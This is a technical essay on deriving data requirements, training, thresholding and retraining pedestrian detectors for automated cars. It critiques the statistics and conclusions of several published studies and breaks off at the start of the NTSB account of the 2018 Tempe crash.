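Labelling instructions have to be specific enough that two annotators make the same decision. For children at dusk, the instructions could define dusk by the sun's position, calculated from the time and place, because exposure settings change how dark an image looks. Annotators cannot know a stranger's age, so the instructions might define "child" as a person who measures under 1.40 metres by lidar. They also need a rule for a child in a pushchair or on an adult's shoulders.

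A reasonable labelling rule can have side effects. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, trained detectors on the 1,000 driving scenes of nuScenes. When they projected the dataset's three-dimensional label boxes into the front camera's images, some boxes belonged to people whom only a side camera could see, so they discarded every box whose centre lay outside the front camera's 70° field of view. nuScenes also drops objects with no lidar or radar measurements, to exclude people who are completely hidden. This rule could also remove a distant child whom the camera sees and the lidar misses.

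An experienced annotator can measure label error by rechecking a random sample with the full video and the lidar data. Suppose this audit finds that 3% of the children at dusk have no label. These children are probably the hardest to see, so the detector may well miss them too. If it misses all of them, a detector that misses 7% of all children at dusk would appear to miss only 4.1%, because the test doesn't count the unlabeled children. The permitted share of missing labels therefore has to be well below the permitted miss rate, and the audit has to cover each important slice separately.

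Automatic labelling saves work but makes the audit more important. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33–36% reduction in manual effort when a segmentation model proposes the outlines, with accuracy close to that of manual labels. They also describe a second check that uses other models to detect labelling errors. If both steps use only the camera image, both may miss a child who appears too dark to make out.

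### Oversampling rare slices

Even correctly labelled children have little influence on training if they are rare. Moustafa and colleagues write a model's total risk as

R = Σₒ p(o)·R(o),

where p(o) is the frequency of subgroup o and R(o) is the average loss in it. They infer that small errors in a rare subgroup can raise the total significantly, but the formula implies the opposite. If children at dusk make up 0.2% of pedestrians and have an average loss like everyone else's, doubling their loss raises the total by only 0.2%. Training can reach a low total while neglecting them.

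Developers can correct this by showing the rare examples more often. To raise a slice from share s to share q of the training examples, they use each of its members

k = q(1 − s) / (s(1 − q))

times as often as the others. Going from 0.2% to 5% requires a factor of about 26. The repetition adds no new children, so if the development data contain only 100, the network may simply memorise them. Developers can detect this on the internal test data, where the miss rate for other children stops falling.

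### Weighting the loss by danger

A child behind a fence and a child stepping into the road belong to the same slice, though only one of them is in danger. Developers can instead give each pedestrian a weight in the training loss:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ·ℓᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 + λκᵢ.

In this formula, ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss for pedestrian i, κᵢ ranges from 0 (no danger) to 1 (greatest danger), and λ determines how much extra weight the most endangered pedestrians receive.

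Lyssenko and colleagues, most of them at Bosch, use a different form. They start from the focal loss, a common choice for object detectors:

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ · log p.

For a pedestrian, p is the probability that the network assigns to "pedestrian". The factor (1 − p)^γ reduces the loss for people whom the network already recognises easily. They replace the exponent γ, normally 2, with γ − κ, so that the loss for an endangered pedestrian shrinks less. They calculate the danger as

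κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3, with κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)²,

where d is the person's distance and d_max is the distance beyond which people no longer count. The term κ_c has the same shape but uses the earliest time at which the car and the person could meet, given every movement that their motion models allow. Distance has to be included because a slow car may take several seconds to reach somebody nearby but could still accelerate.

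They tested two detectors on people within 20 metres whom the car could reach in under 1.7 seconds:

| | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Critical pedestrians found, ordinary focal loss | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Critical pedestrians found, safety-adapted loss | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| Precision for all pedestrians, ordinary focal loss | 78.2% | 31.6% |
| Precision for all pedestrians, safety-adapted loss | 77.8% | 32.2% |

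The test data contain only 159 critical pedestrians. RetinaNet's misses fell from 19 to 15, and FCOS's fell from 13 to 8. Neither drop is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, even if the new loss caused no new misses. With eight misses in 159, FCOS's true miss rate could still be about 9%, so the test does not establish that it meets a 7% limit. Still, both detectors improved, and precision hardly changed, so they did not improve merely by reporting more pedestrians everywhere. RetinaNet also found 0.8 percentage points fewer of the non-critical pedestrians, which is an acceptable trade-off if the improvement on critical ones is real.

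The results give little support to this particular formula. FCOS found just as many critical pedestrians with weighting by distance alone. RetinaNet found only one fewer with γ set to 1 for everyone, at a precision of 83.0%, but the same change reduced the share that FCOS found to 83.0%. The formula also multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p)^(−κ), which for κ = 1 is a factor of 10 at p = 0.9 but only 1.11 at p = 0.1. The loss therefore increases least, in relative terms, for the people whom the network is missing. The plain multiplier wᵢ does not have this drawback, and developers could compare the two.

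Later work weights other kinds of error. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) trains a model to predict where people will walk. Its loss for a position error e is e² up to a threshold and a multiple of e² above it. A project could take this threshold from a requirement, such as the 50 cm tolerance at the crossing. But this weighting depends only on the size of the error, so a large error counts the same whether the person is in the road or on a distant pavement.

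Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, penalise boxes that fail to cover the side of an object nearest to the car. They weight each point of the object by

ω = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α.

They added this loss to SparseDrive, a model that produces both detections and a planned path. The collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while its standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%. They did not test an ordinary overlap loss in SparseDrive, so the distance weighting may account for only part of the gain. The weighting probably changes little for pedestrians. With their strongest setting (α = 4), the front of a person half a metre deep and 10 metres away counts only 11% more than the centre, while the front of a long truck counts many times more than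 its centre.

A weight also has to reflect the harm an error could cause. *EPSM* (2025) combines the danger of missing an object with the severity of the possible collision, which would distinguish a pedestrian from a car at the same distance. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides a data set with danger labels that account for objects' movement, from which developers could obtain κ.

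### Imitating a worn camera

The requirement to cope with defined failures, such as a scratched lens, affects training mainly through augmentation. Developers alter good images to imitate the damage and keep the original labels, so they need not wait for cameras to age. Abbaspour and colleagues list rotation, scaling, brightness changes and added noise as typical alterations, but imitating wear requires more specific ones.

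A real scratch is fixed to the lens, so a simulated one must stay in the same place in every frame of an altered video. If it moved between frames, the network could learn to ignore it by comparing them. The scratch should also flare when a headlight shines on it. If simulated dirt hides a child completely, developers must remove that child from the training labels, as they do with people hidden by darkness. If they shift an image to imitate a loose mounting, the labelled box around a person must move with the image, while the recorded distance to that person stays the same.

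The test still requires real worn cameras. Workshops could return the cameras they replace, and the team could mount each one beside a new camera and record the same people with both. This would measure how much the wear itself raises the miss rate.

### Setting the detection threshold

A trained detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the software reports those above a threshold t. Lowering t reduces misses and increases false alarms. If the score is a well-calibrated probability p, the choice that minimises expected harm is to report a pedestrian when

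p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

where C_false and C_miss are the harms of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. Such a ratio is hard to justify when, as in SMIRK, both errors can kill. Oversampling also distorts the probabilities, so developers have to recalibrate them first.

A derivation that sets limits for both errors leads to a different rule:

choose t so that M_g(t) ≤ m_g for every group g, and F(t) ≤ f.

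M_g is the miss rate in group g, F is the rate of false alarms, and m_g and f are the limits. Suppose the limits are 7% for each group and one false positive per 1,000 images, and the internal test gives these invented results:

| Threshold | Adults missed | Children at dusk missed | False positives per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 11% | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 7% | 19% | 0.3 |

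None of these settings is acceptable. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses too many children at dusk, and at 0.3 it produces too many false alarms. The team could use the lower threshold only for objects in the car's path, or have the car brake lightly when the detector's score is low. Otherwise the team has to change the data, the network or the sensors.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what testers count. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that several boxes around one real pedestrian are less of a problem than false detections scattered across the scene. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows a phantom object that persisted about 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds, or 39 frames. Waiting for three consecutive detections would not have filtered it out.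 To measure ghost braking, testers should therefore count the events that would make the car brake.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes versions of recall and precision that weight each object by its danger. Weighted recall is the total danger of the objects found, divided by the total danger of all objects. It is a better basis for choosing a threshold than plain recall, but it does not replace the separate limits for each group.

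### The fleet loop

Cars on the road encounter situations that no collection plan included. Developers flag the model's errors, label the recordings, retrain the model and release it again. The industry calls this cycle a data flywheel. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Tesla's flywheel had drawn on more than nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop for improving driverless taxis. A model called the Critic reviews recorded drives and flags poor behaviour. The developers generate better alternatives as training data, test the retrained system in a simulator, and use the Critic again to verify the fix. They release the new version only after a separate safety review. Waymo's later *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds rider and community feedback as a source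 of cases, and automatic labelling to categorise them.

The two accounts are good evidence of how the loop works but weak evidence of its effectiveness. Neither gives the share of errors that the loop finds or the miss rates before and after a fix, and Jones (2025) reported in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that Waymo published the earlier account to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

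Developers should also revisit the requirements after a flagged failure, as Paterson and colleagues do after a failed verification test. If a detector misses a child in a carnival costume, adding the recording to the training data may fix the current model, but adding costumes to the requirements' list of clothing also affects every later data set and test.

#### Failures that nobody notices

If the detector misses a child who then stays on the pavement, the car drives on normally and nothing reveals the error. To find such misses, the loop needs a second source of information, for example another sensor, a reviewing model or a passenger. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes a monitor that flags an object detector's safety-critical misses, but warns that the monitor can also overlook them.

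If a monitor catches some kinds of missed detections more often than others, the data it returns will under-represent the kinds it tends to overlook. Suppose a fleet's detector misses 950 people in ordinary conditions and 50 children at dusk. If the monitor catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, it returns 855 ordinary cases and five children. Children at dusk account for 5% of the misses but only 0.6% of the new examples, so retraining on those examples helps them least, even though they have the greatest need for better detection.

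Waymo warns that without a robust Critic, the driving system risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo builds the Critic, the driving system and the simulator from the same foundation model, so all three may miss the same things. Rider feedback is more independent, though a passenger will rarely notice that the car failed to detect a pedestrian if it did not endanger that person. Having people check random samples of ordinary driving against lidar data would give a better estimate of what the loop misses.

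#### Retraining can make another slice worse

Retraining adjusts the whole network, so new examples of children at dusk can change how it responds to cyclists at noon. Abbaspour and colleagues refer to the principle that "changing anything changes everything". Developers therefore have to retest every slice after each retraining. They also have to choose the threshold again, because the new model's scores may mean something different.

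Small slices make this comparison difficult. In a slice of 150 people, a rise in the miss rate from 3% to 6% means only four or five more misses, which can easily be due to chance. With 100 slices and a 5% significance level, about five will seem to have changed even if none has. A practical rule is to require the new model to meet the absolute limit in every slice, and to collect more test data wherever it seems worse than the old one. Running both models on the same people also helps, because testers can then examine each case that only the new model misses.

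#### Using the same test again

If developers add a test image that the model got wrong to the training data, they can no longer test with that image or with the near-copies that a fleet records when it returns to the same streets. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that finds such overlaps between training and test sets by comparing compact fingerprints of the images.

A test set also loses value with repeated use, even if the developers see only the results. Suppose the test passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time. If the developers try 12 unacceptable candidates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. The chance can be higher if they use detailed results to decide what to change.

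A larger test can compensate for repeated attempts if the developers learn only whether each candidate passed. Limiting the total risk of passing a detector that misses too many people to 5% over 12 attempts allows a risk of about 0.4% per attempt. For a miss-rate limit of 7%, the detector then has to find 76 people without a miss, instead of the 42 needed for a single attempt. If testers reveal which people the detector missed, this calculation no longer applies, and the team has to record new people.

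## What worked projects and practitioner studies found

Gauerhof and colleagues checked an existing public data set against their data requirements for the crossing and trained a detector on it. Borg and colleagues generated new data to meet their requirements for SMIRK, then trained a detector and tested it in the simulator.

### Auditing a public data set

JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) is a public collection of videos filmed from inside cars during 240 hours of driving in North America and Eastern Europe. In 25 of them, people cross at marked or signal-controlled crossings. The audit against RQ4 to RQ17 gave these results:

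| Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RQ4, RQ5: road seen from a vehicle, UK crossings | No UK locations and no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic | Not met |
| RQ6: types of pedestrian | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, no range of skin colours, no umbrellas or waterproof jackets | Not met |
| RQ7: image format | Resolution compatible with the car's camera | Met |
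| RQ8: camera position | Just below the mirror instead of just above it | Met |
| RQ9, RQ10: environment and pedestrians | Rain, snow, various ages and walking speeds, but no fog, sunset or runners | Partly met |
| RQ11: distances | Most pedestrians very close to the car, few at 50 metres | Not met |
| RQ12: occlusion | Some people partly hidden by gates or cars | No clear verdict |
| RQ13: effects of failures | No examples | Not met |
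| RQ14 to RQ16: labels | Little information on how annotators drew and checked the boxes | Unknown |
| RQ17: balance | Little information on the number of samples per feature | Unknown |

JAAD was built to study how pedestrians behave, so these gaps are not faults in it. They show that a team can reject a data set for a particular car before training a model on it. The team can also turn each gap into a task. It can film pelican crossings in the UK and perhaps generate fog with an image model, but it needs a failure analysis of the car before it can collect examples for RQ13. JAAD shows groups of up to 11 people, and Gauerhof and colleagues suggest testing the detector first, then adding more images of groups if it does worse on them than on individuals.

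One of the two passes, the one for RQ7, is doubtful. That requirement exists because lenses distort images differently, but the audit compares only resolution. JAAD's videos come from consumer cameras, whereas the car in the example has a stereo camera. A detector that measures distance by comparing two views could not learn to do so from single-camera videos.

The audit also has no requirement that the data sets be independent of each other. JAAD's images cover only five locations, and most of the videos come from one of them. If a team split these videos at random, it would test the detector largely on streets that also appear in the training data. Gauerhof and colleagues mention the five locations when they discuss the trained model, but none of their fourteen data requirements would have revealed the problem.

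### The detector trained on JAAD

The detector is a neural network based on SqueezeNet, a compact design. Gauerhof and colleagues report its log-average miss rate (LAMR), a common measure in pedestrian detection. The LAMR averages the miss rate over several detection thresholds. Its standard definition, which Dollár and colleagues introduced, is

LAMR = exp( (1/9) · Σ ln m(fᵢ) ),

where m(f) is the miss rate at the threshold that produces f false positives per image. The nine values of f run from 0.01 to 1 in equal steps on a logarithmic scale.

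For all pedestrians over 50 pixels tall, the LAMR was 29.03%. It varied greatly with size and occlusion:

| Height in pixels | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | Over 75% hidden | Not hidden, snow on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% | 39.30% |
| 75–100 | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% | 13.78% |
| 100–200 | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% | 9.08% |
| 200–400 | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% | 4.44% |
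| 400–600 | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% | no figure |

The first row matters most for the requirement to identify pedestrians at 50 metres. The car's camera produces images 1,280 pixels wide. If its angle of view is 45°, like SMIRK's, an adult at 50 metres appears 54 pixels tall and a 1.10-metre child 34 pixels tall. Adults at the required distance therefore fall into the group with the highest miss rate, and children are too small to be included in the table.

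RQ1.1 allows the detector to miss a person in at most one of five frames. With a miss rate of 46.78% and independent errors, only 23% of five-frame sequences would meet that limit. Fewer would meet it at SMIRK's limit of one false positive per 1,000 images, because even the strictest threshold in the LAMR allows ten per 1,000.

JAAD has few distant pedestrians, and the detector does worst on pedestrians who appear small in the image. The shortage may well contribute to these errors, but the comparison does not prove it, since small figures are harder for any detector. Retraining with more distant pedestrians would show how much the shortage matters.

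The snow results need similar caution. The detector did better in snow than overall in three of the four size groups with a reported figure. But the videos show snow on the ground, which may make dark clothing stand out, and no falling snow, which could hide a person.

Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the limit on misses in successive frames because they lacked the necessary software pipeline. They also could not test camera wear because they had neither worn cameras nor a validated way to simulate the damage.

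The model dates from 2020, so its miss rates do not represent today's pedestrian detectors, which would probably do better on the same images. The audit is less dated because most of its findings do not depend on the network. For example, the videos contain no fog or pelican crossings, so any detector trained only on them will lack examples of both.

### SMIRK's data and targets

Borg and colleagues kept the human figures and geometric shapes in their three data sets separate:

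| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casually dressed man, woman in business casual clothes, businessman | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casually dressed woman, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Businesswoman, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The developers trained YOLOv5s, a small, widely used object detector, from scratch on about 80% of the development data and used the rest for validation, keeping frames from the same video in the same set. Engineers from a different company who had taken no part in developing the model led the verification.

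The results for the four main targets were as follows. "Cage" means that the anomaly detector also checked the detections.

| Target | Internal test, detector alone | Internal test, with cage | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with cage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% identified within 80 m | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
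| At most 1 false positive per 1,000 images within 80 m | 4.2 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but it fails the last one as written. Under that requirement, 99% of sequences must contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may fail. In the results, they apply a limit of 3% instead. The complete component fails on 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but more than twice the written one.

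These failures also show that the misses were not independent. With the cage, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more misses, but the actual share was six times as high. The cage keeps rejecting an object after one anomaly, which probably explains much of the difference.

The identification rate is too low for a different reason. The calculation divides correct detections by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96%. The component found 98% of the pedestrians present within 80 metres in the verification data.

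The false positives show why the team needed to test with new objects. Developers had set the detection threshold so that the detector alone would meet the false-positive limit on the development data, where the only geometric shape was a cylinder. On the internal test data, the detector produced four times the permitted number of false positives, mostly because it mistook cones and spheres for pedestrians. The cage rejected all the shapes. The remaining false positives were bounding boxes that overlapped too little with a real person, and braking for that person would still be correct.

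The component also met its targets for position and processing speed. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm. This is presumably the sideways error, since SMIRK relies on radar to measure distance. Processing an image took at most 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time available.

### The weak slices

Whether a person was running or walking made little difference to SMIRK's miss rate, but being partly outside the image raised it. In the verification data, the component missed 21.9% of the people entering or leaving the camera's view. The detector alone missed 165 of them, which equals its total number of misses within 50 metres, so people at the edge of the image probably account for all of its misses at that range.

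The detector's training data contained no children, yet the component found the boy in 99.4% of images within 80 metres. Beyond 80 metres, where the targets don't apply, it missed him in 24% of images. This is only weak evidence that real detectors don't need children in their training data, because on SMIRK's empty road the detector may have learned to report almost any upright object. That would also explain the result for the cones.

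The construction worker was a more serious problem. With the cage, the component missed him in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the component must identify pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance". The nearly thirtyfold difference is hard to reconcile with that wording, but the requirement sets no limit that a tester could apply.

That requirement and a similar one about size came from the formal inspection of the system requirements. Both were useful, since the component later performed poorly on an unfamiliar outfit and on a small, distant child. However, the reviewers did not set a numerical limit for either. In a case study by Abbaspour and colleagues, reviewers also check whether each requirement is unambiguous and verifiable. A miss-rate limit of 1% for every human figure would have met both criteria, and the component would have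 failed it for the construction worker.

Automated checks on the data had a similar weakness. Borg and colleagues compared the mix of pedestrians in SMIRK's data with Swedish figures. Children make up 12.5% of the SMIRK data. In Sweden, people under 20 make up 12% of pedestrians killed, but 27% of pedestrians in accidents overall. The team had aimed for a mix resembling that in fatal accidents, then added more women for fairness. But the comparison covers all three data sets together, while the network learned only from the development data, which contain no children. Developers need to run such checks on each data set separately.

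### Two effects of data on the component

The SMIRK developers found direct evidence for one of their data requirements. They trained the detector with and without images of cylinders, and found that it needed these images to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. Cylinders alone were not enough, since the detector still made errors with cones.

In the other case, the anomaly detector could not reliably tell cylinders from people at short range because it had few close-up images to learn from. The team therefore switched it off for objects less than ten metres away. A requirement for more close-up images might have avoided this restriction, but SMIRK's requirement on distances starts at ten metres.

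### What the simulator tests can show

For the system tests, Borg and colleagues used pairwise selection to reduce 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, movement and car speed to 25 scenarios. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes. They then repeated all 38 scenarios, changing each numerical value by up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

A scenario counted as a pass if SMIRK started braking, so the two collisions described earlier were passes. In the milder one, braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact. SMIRK stopped in time in all three scenarios with a stationary pedestrian, a case missing from the training data. Four of the 25 scenarios used the businessman from the development data, which makes them easier than tests with a new figure.

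The construction worker appeared in four other scenarios, and SMIRK braked for him without delay each time. A team that ran only these system tests would not have discovered that the cage sometimes rejects him. Four independent successes show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 53%. Adding the four altered repeats would lower that limit to 31%, but only if these near-copies are treated as independent tests. The large image test found the problem because it included him in hundreds of scenarios.

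SMIRK's success therefore supports only the claim that a team that did not invent AMLAS could follow it from the hazard to a tested component and publish the evidence for others to check. The method produced 34 documents and data sets for an ODD of one road in good weather, and a real ODD would need far more evidence.

The results provide almost no evidence about safety on real roads, because hardly anything in the simulated scenes changes except the clouds and what the developers added. The failures may still be informative, since a component that has trouble with unfamiliar clothing under ideal conditions could easily have more trouble in rain and traffic.

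The project's industry partners were so concerned about liability that the team removed most records of which partner had contributed what. In a commercial project, where a car maker depends on outside suppliers for data and labels, such records would be part of the safety case.

### What practitioners report

Two papers describe how Swedish companies handle these dependencies. Both draw on the same seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, which researchers held between December 2021 and April 2022 and followed with a workshop. Because the papers share a sample, one does not independently confirm the other.

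*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) focuses on how companies break requirements down, a subject that came up in every interview. Participants could often work out roughly what accuracy a vehicle function needed, but found it much harder to derive how precise the labels had to be. They also disagreed about how to break requirements down. One participant starts with a limit of one collision in a billion hours and divides it among the parts of the system. Another rejects this approach, arguing that no set of requirements can capture how an autonomous vehicle should behave.

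*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) covers data and labels. One supplier's customers demand that it "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and the supplier then has to turn that into something feasible. Participants also had no accepted measure of variety. They could count the children in a data set but did not know how to tell whether the children differed enough. The published requirements for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians don't specify how to judge this either.

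Interview participants also described a less orderly sequence than the one in the published derivations. They discovered parts of the ODD during development, and some wrote data specifications while already collecting and labelling data. Fixed contracts between car makers and data suppliers suit this way of working poorly, so some car makers choose suppliers with whom they can keep revising the specification. AMLAS allows such revisions, but developers have to carry each one through to every requirement that depends on it.

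Participants considered inconsistent labels a bigger problem than imprecise bounding boxes. Hundreds of annotators may interpret an instruction differently and give the same type of object different classes in different images. Two of the three label requirements for the crossing concern the size of the box, so they address what these practitioners regard as the smaller problem. Workshop participants also ranked consistency first among the annotation topics, but only by a single vote. It received 16% of the 31 votes, and three other topics received 13% each.

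*RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines the labelling instructions themselves, drawing on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations, mostly in two-hour sessions. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. This question never arose in SMIRK because the simulator supplied every label, but a project on real roads could have both unclear labels for construction workers and an anomaly detector that rejects them.

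Cost and time pressure made these problems worse. One interviewee said a deadline led the team to check 5% of labels by hand instead of 10%. Another said that correcting labelling errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as doing the work properly at first. These are individual estimates, and the researchers did not measure the costs. A third interviewee could not trace a fault to the version of the labels that had caused it, and a safety case needs this traceability.

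Saeeda and colleagues pass on several recommendations. Teams should try new instructions on a small batch and revise whatever annotators find difficult. They should record which version of the instructions each batch followed, so they can find and relabel the affected images after a change. Annotators should also be able to ask an expert about unclear cases, and their pay should not depend only on speed.

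Two other studies had similar findings. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) draws on 10 interviews in the automotive and telecommunications industries and groups 17 underlying difficulties into six areas. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* draws on 16 interviews across 13 organisations in 2025 and links inconsistent thresholds to later rework.

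The agreement between these studies is less convincing than the number of interviews suggests, because much of the evidence comes from the Swedish car industry and several researchers worked on more than one study. Interviews are a good way to find out where people struggle, but they cannot establish how often a vague requirement leads to a system failing to detect a pedestrian.

### The missing comparison

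None of these projects or interview studies ran a controlled comparison of requirement-driven and ordinary data collection. Gauerhof and colleagues identified JAAD's gaps but did not collect the missing data and retrain the detector. Borg and colleagues trained only on data they had generated from their requirements. Their experiment with cylinders and the earlier finding that adding images of wheelchair users improved a detector come closest to such a comparison. Both show that filling a particular gap can help, but neither tests whether deriving requirements leads to better data overall.

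A fair comparison would give two teams the same network and the same budget, including the cost of writing the requirements. One team would collect data from derived requirements, while the other would drive ordinary routes and add data wherever its detector failed. Experienced developers already look for weak spots, so a comparison with purely random collection would overstate the benefit of the requirements. A third group would test both detectors on new people in new places and report the miss rate for each slice of the test data.

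Each detector would need to be tested on about 2,200 different people per slice to reliably distinguish a 5% miss rate from a 7% one (with 80% power at the 5% significance level), if the two detectors were tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same people would probably reduce that number. The researchers would also have to repeat the collection with several teams, because the results from a single pair of teams could differ simply because one team was more skilled.

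## Tracing road failures back to their source

A failure on a public road can expose a weak step in a derivation that simulator tests missed, if investigators can identify that step. They can narrow the search using the satisfaction argument, W, S ⊨ R. If a car harms somebody, then the requirement R was wrong, an assumption in W was false or missing, or some part of the car did not meet its specification S. If that part is the pedestrian detector, investigators also have to determine whether the data had a gap or the model erred despite good data.

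| Source of the failure | Typical evidence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong system requirement | The car met the requirement and still hit somebody | Compare the requirement with the safety goal |
| False assumption about the world | Every component met its specification, but the scene contradicts an assumption | Compare the recording with the written assumptions |
| Missing data | The detector was wrong, and its training data contain few similar cases | Add such cases, retrain, and test on new ones |
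| Model error | The detector was wrong despite many similar, correctly labelled cases | Train a different network on the same data |
| Another part of the system | The detector was right in good time | Replay the scene with perfect detections |

The replay in the last row is useful in every investigation. Engineers run the recorded scene through the car's software, replacing the detector's output with the true positions and labels. If the simulated car still hits the person, better detection alone would not have prevented the crash. If the car stops, the detector contributed to the crash but may not be the only cause, since crashes often require several safeguards to fail together and restoring any one of them might have prevented the crash.

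### The REAL framework

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, turn this kind of diagnosis into a repeating cycle. They call it REAL, short for Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn – and Fail. The cycle starts with a search for failures, which they define in terms of the satisfaction argument:

W(θ), S ⊭ R, where W(θ) is admissible.

Here θ is a set of values that describes one scenario, such as a child crossing from the left in fog, and ⊭ means that the requirement does not follow. (W is D in the paper's notation.) A scenario is admissible if it is physically plausible and inside the ODD. Without that condition, a search program could return thousands of failures in fog so dense that the car should not be driving.

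Engineers then group the failures and name the condition each group shares, which REAL calls an obstacle. In the paper's example, bad weather is one obstacle and a pedestrian who appears too small is another. Bad weather contradicts the assumption that the pedestrian is visible. A child can appear too small on a clear day, when every assumption holds, so the detector has to improve or another part of the car has to compensate.

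REAL lets engineers repair a failure by rewriting R, restating W, or changing S through the training data, the model or the rest of the car. Restating W is often the easiest repair to make and to misuse, since engineers can justifiably exclude dense fog from the ODD but not children. After each repair, the engineers search again because the change may cause new failures. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that this cycle always ends.

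#### The braking experiment

They tested REAL in the CARLA driving simulator, on a car with a YOLOv5s pedestrian detector and conventional braking code. The detector was trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs. A search program generated scenarios from a grammar of permitted pedestrians, surroundings and movements, and prioritised those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

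When only the pedestrian's size varied, the detector was fairly reliable for adults but consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger braking. It also missed the children in 50% fog, and at least one adult in bright clothing caused late braking. Bennaceur and colleagues then tried five repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network (YOLOv5m) | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
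| Further training on 1,000 labelled children from a simulated collection | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
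| Rewritten requirements | Explicit limits on visibility, delay and confidence, with no separately measured effect |

Adding the 1,000 simulated children was enough to eliminate the collisions in normal weather and the failures in fog, so the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the car needed coordinated repairs at several levels. Gentle braking did slightly worse, but it may also help with pedestrians whom nobody thought to include in the data. It causes more needless braking, though the paper doesn't report how often.

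The diagnosis of missing data is also less certain than it looks. The added images differed from the original photographs both in showing children and in coming from a simulator, and either difference could explain why the collisions stopped. In the baseline runs, the detector had been unreliable for simulated adults too. Further training on 1,000 simulated adults would have separated the two explanations. If that had also stopped the collisions with children, the detector's main problem would have been too little training on simulated figures, rather than too little on children.

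The explanation for the larger network's late braking is also doubtful. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the delay to slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Something else probably delayed the braking, and a team that accepted the explanation might buy a faster computer without fixing the fault.

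The samples are small. The original fog test used five runs per pedestrian type, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at 95% confidence. Two collisions in 25 runs are compatible with a rate of up to 23%. The team grouped the failures by hand, involved no outside stakeholders, and did not compare REAL with another approach. The experiment therefore shows how an engineer can link a failure to a requirement and a repair, but not that the framework leads to better repairs than ordinary debugging.

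REAL also finds failures only in scenarios that its grammar can express. The experiment varied pedestrians' size, distance, direction and clothing, along with the weather. Bennaceur and colleagues note that the grammar would need extending to cover an encounter between a pedestrian and a cyclist, or a person pushing a bicycle.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road with a 72 km/h limit, about 115 metres from the nearest crossing. The software was driving the modified Volvo, and an operator sat at the wheel to intervene if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving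 System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
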